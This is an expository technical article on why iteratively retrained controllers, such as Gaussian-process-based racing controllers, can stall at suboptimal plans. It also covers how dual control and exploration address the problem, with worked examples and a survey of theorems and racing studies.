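# Stalled learning in iteratively retrained controllers, and exploration guided by Gaussian-process uncertainty

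## How a controller learns from its own runs

A controller is a program that reads the state of a physical system, such as its position, speed or temperature, many times a second and sets the system's inputs, such as a steering angle or a valve opening. Many controllers choose those inputs using a model, a set of equations that predicts how the system will respond. When a task repeats, as it does for a car on a circuit, iterative control uses measurements from each run to correct the model or change the plan. A better model should give a better next run, but if every run follows the plan that looks best under the current model, the data may never reveal a better plan. Learning then stalls, meaning that new runs no longer change the plan even though a better one exists.

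Autonomous racing is a convenient example because lap time is a single, unambiguous measure of success, and because a fast car works near the limit of its tyres' grip, where simple physics models are inaccurate. Many researchers use Gaussian processes, a regression method that gives a variance with every prediction, for the part of the model that is learned from data.

### The loop, lap by lap

In *Active Exploration in Iterative Gaussian Process Regression for Uncertainty Modeling* (2024), Benciolini, Tang and colleagues describe a complete learning loop for racing, which they ran in the driving simulator Gran Turismo Sport. The loop starts from a nominal model, which engineers derive from physics before any learning. They use a "bicycle" model, which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel. Its state consists of forward speed, sideways speed, rate of turn, heading, distance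 from a reference line and distance travelled along that line, and its inputs are steering angle and acceleration. The model is quick to compute but neglects effects such as the shift of weight under braking and cornering.

Before the lap, a planner uses this model to compute the trajectory that would give the shortest lap time if the model were right. The computation is slow and runs offline.

During the lap, a second program tracks the trajectory by model predictive control (MPC). MPC finds the best sequence of inputs over a short future horizon, applies only the first, and then solves the problem again from the new state (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*). In the racing loop, the best sequence keeps the car close to the planned trajectory without jerking the steering wheel. It must also keep the car on the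 track and within its steering and acceleration limits.

The car never moves quite as the nominal model predicts, and the software records the difference at every time step. If $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the input, $T$ the time between steps and $f$ the rate of change under the nominal model, the recorded error is

$$y_k = x_{k+1} - \left(x_k + T f(x_k,u_k)\right).$$

After the lap, the software uses these errors to train a residual model, a learned correction that it adds to the physics model. Benciolini and colleagues correct only sideways speed and rate of turn, which contribute most to the prediction error, and they predict the correction from those two quantities and the steering angle. They train separate residual models for the planner and the MPC because the MPC uses a linearised version of the physics and so makes different errors. The planner then uses its corrected model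 to compute a new trajectory for the next lap.

Some racing systems use their runs to improve how well they track the race line, but never update the line itself. Kebbati, Rauh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based model predictive control with moving horizon state estimation for autonomous racing*, compute the line once, offline, from a detailed model of a one-tenth-scale car. That model is too slow for real-time use, so their MPC runs on a simpler one that ignores tyre slip, corrected by a residual model trained on errors from earlier laps. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Track-centric Iterative Learning for Global Trajectory Optimization in Autonomous Racing*, object that such a car only gets better at following a reference that came from imperfect physics. Their own loop re-optimises the whole trajectory after each update by simulating candidate laps on the learned dynamics, and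 it cut lap times by up to 20.7% compared with a baseline that used only the nominal model.

### The controller decides which data exist

Textbook machine learning usually starts from a data set that somebody else has collected. The lecture notes *Gaussian processes* (Do, 2008) describe the classical pattern, in which the training examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution and the algorithm fits a model to them to predict further examples. The model does not affect which examples it is trained on.

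In the racing loop, the model determines the plan, the plan determines where the car goes, and the car measures the model's prediction errors only there. If every planned lap takes a corner at 100 km/h, the data contain nothing about how the tyres behave in that corner at 120 km/h. Benciolini and colleagues note that the states on a tracked lap cluster in a small region around the reference path, which limits what the residual model can learn for both planning and tracking. More laps add data mostly from places the car has already visited.

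### Gaussian-process regression

What a controller can learn from such data depends on the regression method. The textbook chapter *Regression* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) defines a Gaussian process (GP) as a set of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. In regression, each possible input $z$ has one variable, the value $g(z)$ of the unknown function. In the racing case, $z$ consists of the three features and $g(z)$ is one component of the prediction error.

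The user first chooses a prior, a distribution over functions that holds before any data arrive. Its mean is usually zero, which for a residual model amounts to taking the physics as correct until measurements show otherwise. Its covariance comes from a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs go together. The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

$$k(z,z') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

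Here $\sigma_f^2$, the signal variance, sets how large the function's values tend to be. The length scale $\ell$ is roughly the distance one must move in the input space before the function can change much, and function values at inputs several length scales apart are almost unrelated. Each measurement includes independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$.

Suppose that the car has recorded $n$ errors, collected in the vector $\mathbf{y}$, at inputs $z_1,\dots,z_n$. Let $K$ be the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values between those inputs, $I$ the identity matrix and $\mathbf{k}(z)$ the list of kernel values between them and a new input $z$. Conditioning the prior on the data gives a Gaussian prediction at $z$ with

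$$\text{mean:}\quad \mu(z) = \mathbf{k}(z)^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y},$$

$$\text{variance:}\quad \sigma^2(z) = k(z,z) - \mathbf{k}(z)^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(z).$$

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. It stays close to them near the data and returns to zero far away, where the corrected model reduces to the physics model. The posterior variance is the prior variance minus the reduction from the measurements.

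The measured values $\mathbf{y}$ appear in the first formula but not in the second, so with fixed kernel settings the variance depends on where the car took its measurements, not on the values it measured. For example, with $\sigma_f = 1$, $\ell = 1$ and $\sigma_n = 0.1$, a single measurement reduces the variance at that input from 1 to about 0.01. One length scale away the variance drops only to 0.636, and three length scales away it stays at almost exactly 1. Repeating the measurement at the same input averages out noise but does very little to improve the model elsewhere. After a hundred repetitions, the variance one length scale away has fallen only from 0.636 to 0.632.

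Because the variance does not depend on the measured outcomes, an engineer can calculate before a run how far a proposed trajectory would reduce it, using only the inputs that the car would visit. The drawback is that even a very surprising measurement does not, by itself, increase the model's uncertainty.

Engineers rarely keep the kernel settings fixed. They usually choose $\sigma_f$, $\ell$ and $\sigma_n$ by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the measured values, so those values affect the variance through the settings. Rasmussen and Williams show how much the settings matter by fitting one data set with three length scales. The data came from a process with a length scale of 1 and a noise level of 0.1. When they set the length scale to 0.3, the best-fitting noise level fell to 0.00005 and the error bars widened quickly between the data points.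 When they set it to 3, the noise level rose to 0.89 and the model treated most of the variation as noise.

### What MPC does with the mean and the variance

A GP-based MPC adds the posterior mean to the nominal model and predicts with the sum. It uses the posterior variance in the constraints. A Gaussian error has no upper limit, so no finite margin can rule out every violation. Engineers instead use a chance constraint, which requires the system to respect a limit with at least a chosen probability. To meet it, the MPC tightens the constraint. It adds up the model's uncertainty along the predicted path and keeps the predicted state away from the limit by a margin that grows with that uncertainty. In the racing loop of Benciolini and colleagues, the usable track narrows wherever the predicted position is less certain.

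In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) simulate a car crossing hilly ground under a speed limit, using a GP model of the terrain that has a gap in its data. The controller keeps the predicted speed plus $\beta$ predicted standard deviations below the limit. With $\beta = 0$, which ignores the variance, the car broke the limit. Raising $\beta$ to 2 reduced the violations but increased the value of the controller's cost function. Adding measurements from inside the gap brought the cost at $\beta = 2$ back down, and the car kept to the limit.

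Uncertainty therefore reduces performance, and the right data can make this loss smaller. But the tightened problem does not reward collecting that data. The margin is widest where measurements are missing, so it tends to push the plan away from those places.

### Exploitation, exploration and Feldbaum's problem

A controller exploits when it takes the action its current model rates best, and explores when it acts partly to gain information that this action would not give. *Revisiting Dynamic Programming for Exploration* (Wang, Colin and colleagues, 2025) describes exploitation as aiming for good short-term performance, and exploration as giving up some of that performance for better control later.

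The simplest form of exploitation is certainty-equivalent control, which treats the current estimate of an unknown quantity as if it were correct. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026) recall in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* that this is optimal for known linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, where the controller has only noisy measurements of the state. In those problems, the choice of input does not affect how accurately the controller can estimate the state, so exploring gains no information. When the dynamics are unknown, the input usually does affect what the next measurement reveals, and certainty equivalence is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

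Learning is passive when the controller uses whatever data normal operation produces, and active when it chooses inputs or trajectories for the information they will give. The ordinary lap loop learns passively. It is certainty-equivalent when it plans with the posterior mean alone. Constraint tightening makes it more cautious, but it still learns passively.

Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, introduced dual control, in which the controller weighs an input's immediate effect together with the information it will bring, in a single optimisation problem. *Dual control theory. II* (1960) derived the optimal algorithm in general form using dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last decision and finds the best input for every situation that could arise. Each situation includes the controller's state of knowledge, a probability distribution over everything unknown, which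 makes computing the optimal inputs intractable in practice. With ten unknown parameters and Gaussian uncertainty, the state of knowledge takes 65 numbers (ten means and 55 variances and covariances), and a table with ten values for each would have $10^{65}$ entries. Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, therefore stresses the need for simpler, suboptimal dual controllers.

Wang, Colin and colleagues give a miniature version that one can solve by hand. A controller makes two decisions about a system with one unknown parameter $\theta$, for which it has an estimate $\hat\theta$ with variance $P$. Each input $u$ costs $u^2 + 2\theta u + 2\theta^2$ and yields a measurement $\theta u$ plus noise of variance 1. The certainty-equivalent input is $-\hat\theta$. For the first of the two decisions, dynamic programming instead minimises

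$$u^2 + 2\hat\theta u + \frac{P}{1+Pu^2},$$

where the last term is the variance that remains after the measurement. Take $\hat\theta = 0$ and $P = 2$. The certainty-equivalent input is then zero, the measurement contains only noise, and the expression equals 2. An input of about 0.71 in either direction costs 0.5 now, halves the variance and brings the total down to 1.5. The same formula also shows when exploration is not worth its cost: with $\hat\theta = 0$ and $P$ at or below 1, the best first input is zero, and the optimal controller does not probe at all.

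Beyond two steps, even this one-parameter problem generally has no closed-form solution. Exact results exist for some special cases. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives an explicit optimal controller for a class of linear systems with a single input, under worst-case assumptions about parameters and disturbances. The controller explores at first and becomes certainty-equivalent once it has collected enough data. *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson, 2026) proves that standard dynamic-programming algorithms converge for a linear regression problem with several unknown parameters, after replacing the Gaussian noise with a discrete substitute. A racing car with a GP residual model lies well outside both cases, so its engineers have to approximate the trade-off between performance and information or, as in the ordinary lap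 loop, leave information out of the objective.

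## Why repeating the best-known trajectory can stop learning

A learning loop has reached a fixed point when retraining on the latest run gives the same plan as before. The model only has to predict correctly along the trajectory the planner recommends for this to happen. The run then produces no new errors to learn from, so retraining leaves the model unchanged and the planner recommends the same trajectory again. The model can still be wrong about every other trajectory, because the planner rejects those using predictions that no run has checked.

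Repeated exploitation tends to remove model errors that make bad plans look good, but it tends to keep errors that make good plans look bad. If the model overestimates a car's grip in a corner, the planner sends the car in too fast, the car slides, and the measurements correct the model. If the model underestimates the grip, the planner chooses a slower line, the car follows it without trouble, and the error stays.

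### A wrong model that fits every run

A system with one state $x$ and one input $u$ is enough to show the problem. The true system is $x' = x + u$, where $x'$ is the state one step later, and the controller should minimise $x'^2 + u^2$. It uses the rule $u = -kx$, where the number $k$ is the gain. The engineer knows that the system has the form $x' = ax + bu$, but not that $a$ and $b$ both equal 1. For any estimates of $a$ and $b$, the gain with the lowest predicted cost is

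$$k = \frac{ab}{1+b^2}.$$

Suppose a few noisy early measurements produce the estimates $a = 5/3$ and $b = 2$. The formula then gives $k = 2/3$, and the model predicts $x' = (5/3 - 4/3)x = x/3$. The real system also moves to $x' = (1 - 2/3)x = x/3$. The prediction stays correct from any starting state, however often the controller repeats the step.

With the true values of $a$ and $b$, however, the best gain is $1/2$. Starting from $x = 1$, a gain of $2/3$ gives a cost of $1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9$, while a gain of $1/2$ gives $1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2$. The controller's cost is therefore about 11% higher than necessary on every run. Its model predicts a cost of 0.69 for the better gain, so switching appears to make the cost worse.

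The error can persist because the input is always the same multiple of the state, so measurements determine only the combination $a - kb$, not $a$ and $b$ separately. Random disturbances to the state do not help in this example because the input changes in proportion, although in some other problems they supply the missing variation without deliberate exploration.

The estimates $5/3$ and $2$ may look like an unlucky coincidence, but every gain between 0 and 1 has a matching pair of its own. If

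$$b = \frac{k}{1-k} \quad\text{and}\quad a = 1-k+\frac{k^2}{1-k},$$

the model fits all data collected with gain $k$ and recommends $k$ again. For $k = 0.9$ the pair is $a = 8.2$ and $b = 9$, and the cost is 64% above the minimum. Out of this whole range of fixed points, only $k = 1/2$ is the right answer.

Van Schuppen (1994), in *Tuning of Gaussian Stochastic Control Systems*, proves that the same thing happens in a broad class of linear systems with Gaussian noise. He compares three closed loops, each combining a system with a controller. The real loop combines the true system with a controller designed from the estimated model. The imaginary loop combines that same controller with the estimated model, and is what the engineer believes is running. The ideal loop combines the true system with a controller designed from the true system. Once the estimates have settled, the real and imaginary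 loops produce statistically identical outputs, and van Schuppen asks whether the real loop then performs as well as the ideal one.

For systems with one input, a fully observed state and noise that reaches every part of that state, a model that matches the data always gives the right controller under pole placement, in which the engineer specifies in advance how the state should decay. But under linear-quadratic control, which minimises a sum of squared states and inputs, such a model gives the right controller only in exceptional cases.

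The one-state example suggests why. If the engineer had only required $x' = x/3$, any model that correctly predicted $x' = x/3$ would have met the requirement. Finding the lowest cost requires comparing the current gain with gains that the controller is not using, and the data contain no direct evidence about those. Finding the shortest possible lap requires the same kind of comparison.

A single step with a different gain would expose the error. With $u = 0$ and $x = 1$, the model predicts $5/3$, but the real state stays at 1. Combined with the data from the usual gain, this measurement shows that $a$ and $b$ are both 1. If the software keeps the measurement and there is little noise, the estimates cannot remain at $5/3$ and $2$. Learning can therefore stall only if the gain doesn't vary, the variation fades before its effect outweighs the noise, or the data from it are lost, for example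 because the software retrains only on recent runs.

### A Gaussian process with three braking points

A GP's posterior variance does not prevent a stall if the controller ranks plans by the posterior mean alone. Suppose that a car can brake for a corner at one of three points, labelled 0, 1 and 2, and that a GP models the lap time directly. The prior mean is 10 s at every point, the prior standard deviation is 1 s, and the kernel is squared-exponential with a length scale of 1. On the first lap the car brakes at point 0 and records 9.5 s, without measurement noise. The formulas for GP regression then give:

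| Braking point | Posterior mean (s) | Posterior variance (s²) | Predicted chance of beating 9.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.50 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 9.70 | 0.632 | 40% |
| 2 | 9.93 | 0.982 | 33% |

Point 0 has the lowest mean, so the car brakes there again and records 9.5 s again. Braking at point 2 would actually take 8.8 s, but as long as the car keeps repeating point 0, the predicted mean for point 2 stays at 9.93 s and its variance at 0.982. Under the GP, point 2 has a one-in-three chance of being faster. Ranking by the mean ignores that chance, whereas an optimistic rule would take it into account.

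Whether the loop stalls depends on how the first result compares with the prior mean. If the lap at point 0 had taken 10.5 s, the three means would have been 10.50, 10.30 and 10.07 s, and the controller would have moved to point 2 and found the fast lap. It would also have moved if the prior mean had been 9 s, because a lap of 9.5 s would then have been slower than the prior mean.

In the racing loop, predictions for places the car hasn't tried come mainly from the physics model. If that model underestimates what the car can do, those places look slow and learning can stall. If it overestimates the car, the loop explores new places, but only because of the model's error.

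### Theorems on incomplete learning

Economists and control theorists have studied this problem since the 1970s. Using models much simpler than a model of a racing car, they have established when a certainty-equivalent controller can go wrong permanently.

*Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set* (Borkar and Varaiya, 1979) considers a system that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend on the current state, the chosen action and an unknown parameter. The parameter belongs to a known finite set, and the engineer has fixed a control law for each possible value. At every step, the controller finds the value that makes the data most likely and applies the law for that value. Borkar and Varaiya proved that the estimate converges to a value that predicts the correct transition probabilities under its own control law. This value may not be the true one,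 because two values can give the same predictions under one law and different predictions under another, as the two sets of estimates did in the one-state example.

In *Some Experimental Results on the Statistical Properties of Least Squares Estimates in Control Problems*, Taylor and Anderson (1976) simulated a controller that tries to bring an output $y = \alpha + \beta x + \text{noise}$ to a target $y^*$, where $x$ is now the input and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unknown. After each measurement, the controller fits a straight line by least squares and chooses the input that would hit the target if the line were right. They concluded that this rule converges to the right input with probability one.

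Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, disproved this. They restricted the input to an interval and found parameter values for which the input converges, with positive probability, to a wrong value at the edge of the interval. A few unlucky early measurements can give a poor estimate of the slope, and the rule then sets the input to the limit of the interval. Every later measurement uses that same input, and repeated measurements at one input do not by themselves give any more information about the slope.

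Den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, extended the proof to a seller who knows that average demand falls linearly with price, but does not know the slope or intercept. In each period the seller charges the price that would maximise revenue under the current estimates. With positive probability, the price goes to its upper limit in the third period and stays there. They concede that this probability may be very small, and that a real manager would raise the limit. But their simulations suggest that prices can also settle inside the allowed range, and that the final price differs from the best one with probability one.

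They also explain why pricing is harder than hitting a target. In the target problem, if the fitted line is correct at the current input and recommends that input again, the expected output is on target even if the slope is wrong. In the pricing problem, a wrong line that meets the same two conditions always recommends the wrong price. Pole placement and cost minimization differ in the same way.

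Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, showed that learning can stall even when inputs have no limits. In their basic model, the output is $y_t = \theta x_t + \varepsilon_t$, where $\theta$ is a single unknown number and $\varepsilon_t$ is independent Gaussian noise. The controller estimates $\theta$ by least squares from all past data and sets the next input to $\psi(\hat\theta)$, where $\psi$ gives the best input for each value of $\theta$. They assume that $\psi$ is always increasing or always decreasing, and that the absolute value of its slope stays between two positive bounds. The inputs and the possible values of $\theta$ are unbounded.

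When the input is zero, the output is pure noise and the controller learns nothing from it. Let $\zeta$ be the estimate for which $\psi(\zeta) = 0$. A controller that reached $\zeta$ exactly would apply zero input and never change its estimate again. This has probability zero, but the estimate can still drift towards $\zeta$. Near $\zeta$ the inputs are small, the measurements contain little signal, and the estimate hardly moves. Keskin and Zeevi prove that whenever the true $\theta$ differs from $\zeta$, the estimate converges to $\zeta$ with positive probability. They call this incomplete learning.

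In their simulation, $\theta = 2.5$, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the first input is 1 and the rule is $\psi(\theta) = \theta - 1$, so the right input is 1.5. On 20% of 2,000 simulated paths, the estimate went to 1 and the input to zero, and those paths were still stuck after 30,000 steps. The other 80% approached the right value. Certainty equivalence therefore usually worked in this example, but an engineer who runs the loop only once cannot rely on that. With a nonlinear response and twice as much noise, 30% of paths stalled.

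Keskin and Zeevi also simulated a problem in which both the intercept and the slope are unknown. The useless input is then the average of all past inputs, because in the limit another measurement there does not change the least-squares line. That average moves as data accumulate, so the controller can get stuck at many different values. In the simulation the best input was 1.1, and the paths settled at various inputs around it. They leave a proof for this case to future research.

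### Caution can turn learning off

None of these controllers accounts for its own uncertainty. A cautious controller does, by minimising the expected cost over all possible values of the unknown quantity, but this can slow learning even more.

Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, explain the problem with the system $x' = ax + bu + \text{noise}$, where $a$ is known. The controller's knowledge of $b$ is a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If the cost of a step is $x'^2 + ru^2$, the certainty-equivalent input and the cautious input are

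$$u_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{a\mu x}{r+\mu^2}, \qquad u_{\text{cautious}} = -\frac{a\mu x}{r+\mu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The extra $\sigma^2$ appears because $b$ multiplies the input. When the controller is unsure of $b$, a large input makes the next state hard to predict, and the squared cost penalises that. After the step, the variance of $b$ falls to

$$\sigma^2_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma^2 Q}{Q + u^2\sigma^2},$$

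where $Q$ is the noise variance. A small input barely reduces it.

Let $a$, $x$, $r$, $\mu$ and $Q$ all equal 1, and let $\sigma^2 = 98$. The cautious input is $-0.01$, which reduces the variance only from 98 to about 97. The certainty-equivalent input is $-0.5$, which would reduce it to 3.8. The cautious input is small because the input's effect is uncertain, and such a small input does little to reduce that uncertainty.

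Control engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon, the subject of Wittenmark's report *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971). *Dual control and prevention of the turn-off phenomenon* (Mookerjee, Bar-Shalom and Molusis, 1985) examines a cautious controller and a dual controller on a simplified model of helicopter vibration, in which the control inputs have a constant but unknown effect on the vibration.

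Turn-off is most serious when the system changes over time. In the numerical example, each step still removes a little uncertainty if $b$ is constant. But if $b$ drifts enough to add 2 to its variance at every step, the uncertainty grows faster than the measurements reduce it, and the next input is even smaller. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2024), a set of lecture slides from DTU Compute at the Technical University of Denmark, therefore recommends cautious control for systems with constant or almost constant parameters, but not for time-varying systems in general. *Sub-optimal dual adaptive controllers* (DTU Compute, 2025) gives one simple remedy, which is to set a minimum size for the input. According to the slides, this does not prevent turn-off but adds a disturbance when it happens.

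Caution can have a similar effect in the braking example. Suppose again that the first lap takes 10.5 s. A controller that uses only the mean would then move to point 2. A cautious controller that adds one standard deviation to each predicted lap time gets 10.50, 11.10 and 11.06 s for the three points, so it stays at point 0, even though the mean prediction is faster at both of the others. Constraint tightening in GP-based MPC can keep a car on its old line in the same way.

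### How much variation prevents a stall

In Keskin and Zeevi's model, information about $\theta$ accumulates as the sum of the squared inputs, $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_t^2$. The estimate converges to the truth if this sum grows without limit, and to $\zeta$ if it levels off. Learning can therefore stall even with endless data, if the measurements become less informative fast enough that the total stays finite.

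If the intercept is also unknown, learning depends on how far the inputs spread around their own average. Den Boer and Zwart attribute the failure of certainty-equivalent pricing to prices that settle "too quickly". They prove that the estimates converge to the truth if the variance of past prices after $t$ periods stays above $c\,t^{\alpha-1}$, for some $c > 0$ and some $\alpha$ between $1/2$ and 1. The variance can therefore shrink almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$, to about a hundredth of $c$ after 10,000 periods, without causing a stall.

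Changes in the system itself do not reliably replace variation in the inputs. When Keskin and Zeevi let the true $\theta$ move slowly up and down within a fixed range, 20% of paths still stalled. When it followed a random walk, the share rose to about 45%. Only a steady drift away from $\zeta$ helped. It made the inputs larger and the measurements more informative, and more than 96% of paths kept track of the parameter.

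Prior knowledge can also rule out a stall. Keskin and Zeevi prove that certainty equivalence finds the true $\theta$ with probability one if the engineer knows enough to exclude the value $\zeta$. In the one-state example, knowing that $b = 1$ would be enough, since the observed $x' = x/3$ would then imply $a = 1$. Van Schuppen proves a similar result for a class of systems in which the effect of the input is known and only certain coefficients of the system's own motion are unknown. A stall is therefore a greater risk for a flexible model, because more of the model must be learned from data. A GP with a short length scale is such a model, because each measurement affects only nearby predictions.

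Discarding old data can help or hurt, depending on the problem. Keskin and Zeevi propose a controller that holds each input fixed for a period, estimates $\theta$ from that period alone, and lengthens the period when the input is small, so that every estimate uses enough new information. They prove that this controller avoids incomplete learning without deliberate exploration. In the simulation where 20% of paths had stalled, more than 95% now came within 5% of the true value. But the proof covers only a single unknown parameter. With two unknowns, as in the one-state example, data from a period with one fixed gain determine only $a - kb$, however long the period lasts. Discarding data from other gains would then remove the evidence that could end the stall.

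These theorems describe behavior after infinitely many steps, but a racing team may have only a few dozen laps. In that time, very slow learning is as bad as none. Taylor (1976), in *Methods of Efficient Parameter Estimation in Control Problems*, found that several well-known control rules give estimates whose variance declines "extremely slowly" as data accumulate. Taylor suggested modified certainty-equivalent rules that improve the estimates with relatively little loss of control performance.

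A stall is not always a mistake. Keskin and Zeevi borrowed the term "incomplete learning" from Rothschild, who in 1974 studied a decision maker who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and values later payoffs less than earlier ones. Even the optimal strategy, which fully accounts for the value of information, can settle permanently on an inferior option. McLennan and a co-author reached a related conclusion for problems with one uninformative action. If a decision maker who considers only the immediate payoff can get trapped at that action, so can an optimal one who gives the future a positive but small enough weight. Similarly, a racing team with three laps left may well do best to keep its current line.

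### Other reasons why a plan stops changing

A plan can also stop changing because the planner is stuck. Planners usually search for a fast trajectory by making small changes to an existing one, and they stop when no small change improves it. This local optimum may be much slower than a very different trajectory that the same model already rates as better. More laps are the wrong remedy here, and the engineer can instead restart the search from another trajectory or evaluate the alternative in the model. A learning stall, by contrast, can happen even when the search is perfect. The controller in the braking example compares all three points and still chooses the wrong one because its predictions are wrong.

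Estimation can also get stuck when the fitting error has several minima and the software finds the wrong one. Keskin and Zeevi exclude this case from their analysis, so their theorems cover only stalls caused by missing information.

A model class that is too weak causes a different problem, because no choice of parameters predicts both the current trajectory and the better one. For example, the residual model of Benciolini and colleagues does not use acceleration to predict the error. If the error in some corner depended strongly on acceleration, data from more varied laps would not help, and the engineer would have to add acceleration as a feature. Both worked examples and the theorems of van Schuppen and of Keskin and Zeevi assume a model that can represent the truth, so a stall can occur even with an ideal model class. To distinguish the two problems, an engineer can retrain on data from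 the better trajectory. A stalled model will then predict that trajectory correctly, but a model that is too weak will still get it wrong or start to mispredict the old one.

Finally, the plan may have stopped changing because it is the best one. This case is the hardest to tell from a stall, because the loop's records can be identical. If braking at point 2 took 10.2 s instead of 8.8 s, point 0 might well be the best choice. The car would still record 9.5 s on every lap, and the GP would still give point 2 a mean of 9.93 s and a variance of 0.982. Variance is high away from the current trajectory because the controller has not tried those places, whether or not they are better. To find out, the engineer needs a run at another braking point or evidence from outside the loop, such as a faster lap by a human driver in the same car.

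## The view that exploiting near the task is enough

A racing controller needs an accurate model only of the speeds, steering angles and slides that occur on a fast lap. Defenders of exploitation argue that driving the best-known lap is the most efficient way to get such a model. The car has to drive laps anyway, so collecting the data requires no extra driving, and each lap differs little from one it has already completed, which keeps the danger low. Nam and colleagues recommend this approach where real-world data are expensive or unsafe to collect. They aim for accuracy along the trajectory they are optimising rather than across all possible driving, and they report that this takes far fewer real trials.

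Repeated exploitation can still reach a fixed point short of the best lap. Defenders of exploitation can reply that racing loops keep improving in experiments, and that a real system never repeats a run exactly, so disturbances add some variation without deliberate exploration. Control theorists have studied the effect of disturbances in detail for linear systems.

### Building on completed laps

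Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Error Dynamics Regression for Autonomous Racing*, describe a circular problem. The car needs data from higher speeds to drive safely at those speeds, but it can only collect that data by driving faster. They raise the speed gradually with a method called learning MPC.

The first laps can come from a human driver or from a slow controller that follows the centre line. For every state on a completed lap, the software records how long the car took to reach the finish. On the next lap, MPC plans a short path that ends among these recorded states and minimises the time on the path plus the recorded time from its end to the finish. The path can be new, so the car can brake a little later or take a tighter line, but it always ends in a state similar to ones from which the car has finished before. The model combines a physics-based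 bicycle model with a local linear correction, fitted mainly to nearby measurements. Where there are none, the correction shrinks towards zero, leaving only the bicycle model.

Xue and colleagues ran this controller on a full-size car from the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a competition for driverless race cars. Its line through a hairpin improved from the first lap to the fifth, and again by the twentieth. They describe the process as incremental exploration, but the controller never chooses an input to gain information, so it counts as exploitation here.

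Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IteraOptiRacing*, use past laps in a similar way for cars that must also overtake. They argue that, on a clear track, the car can finish the lap from any point at least as quickly as on earlier laps, and therefore reaches time-optimal driving after several laps. This conclusion does not follow from the premise alone, because lap times that never rise can still settle above the minimum, for example if the model underestimates the grip in a corner.

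### Optimising the whole lap on a learned model

Nam and colleagues plan the full lap instead of a short path. They train a GP on the bicycle model's errors in forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. The GP's inputs are those three quantities plus acceleration and steering angle. Position on the track is not an input, so measurements from one corner also correct the model in any other corner where the car moves in a similar way. One lap can therefore improve predictions for lines the car has never driven.

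Two curves describe each candidate lap. One gives the car's distance from the centre line and the other gives its speed, both at 256 points around the track. A wavelet transform splits each curve into a coarse shape and finer details. Nam and colleagues keep the initial trajectory's finer details and vary only the five coarsest coefficients of each curve, which leaves ten numbers to optimise.

They search for the best ten numbers by Bayesian optimisation, a method that fits a GP to the results of past trials and uses it to choose the next one. Each trial is a simulated lap in which the tracking controller drives the learned model of the car. After 70 trials, the real car drives the candidate with the fastest simulated lap. The software adds the new measurements to all the earlier ones, retrains the residual model and starts the next search.

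Nam and colleagues compared their method with the one in *Double-Iterative Gaussian Process Regression for Modeling Error Compensation in Autonomous Racing* (Su, Hao and colleagues, 2023), which also updates both the planner and the tracking controller after every lap, with a separate GP correction for each. Another method in the comparison uses a learned correction for tracking but never changes the planned line. Nam and colleagues also tested their own planner on a data set of the same size that they had collected in advance from arbitrary trajectories. The planner used these data for a single optimisation, without further updates.

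The table gives the lap times from one simulated scenario. The predicted time is the one that belongs to each method's last plan.

| Method | Predicted lap (s) | Real lap, iteration 1 (s) | Real lap, iteration 5 (s) | Real lap, iteration 10 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics model only | 6.93 | 11.20 | no updates | no updates |
| Learned correction for tracking only | 6.93 | 10.25 | 9.75 | 9.80 |
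| Double GP of Su and colleagues | 8.95 | 9.80 | 9.55 | 9.55 |
| Planner of Nam and colleagues, arbitrary data | 9.25 | 9.55 | no updates | no updates |
| Full loop of Nam and colleagues | 8.75 | 9.50 | 9.15 | 8.75 |

Over 15 scenarios with random tracks and altered tyre and inertia parameters, the full loop reduced lap times by an average of 20.7% relative to the physics model alone. The abstract gives this figure as the maximum, but the results section gives it as the average. The scenario in the table supports the average, since its lap time fell from 11.2 to 8.75 s, a reduction of 21.9%, which exceeds the stated maximum.

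Nam and colleagues then tested the loop on a one-tenth-scale car on an indoor track, with three trials per iteration. The loop produced the lowest lap times of the methods they compared, whether they had tuned the tracking controller well or badly.

### Where the gain came from

The comparison with arbitrary data is the most direct evidence for exploitation. Nam and colleagues attribute the 9.55 s result to a model of the whole driving envelope not being accurate enough in the regions the search explored. Their residual model summarises the data with only 200 representative points, so a wider spread of data leaves fewer points for the fast lap. The full loop did about as well after its first update, when its only data came from the initial trajectory.

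But arbitrary trajectories are a weak form of exploration, because they were not chosen to be informative about a fast lap. The test did not include a method that picks informative runs, such as the one in *Learning to Drift in Extreme Turning with Active Exploration* (2024) for a drifting car. The full loop also had nine more chances to correct its plan. The result therefore favours data near the task over scattered data, but it does not show that the current best trajectory is the best place near the task to collect them.

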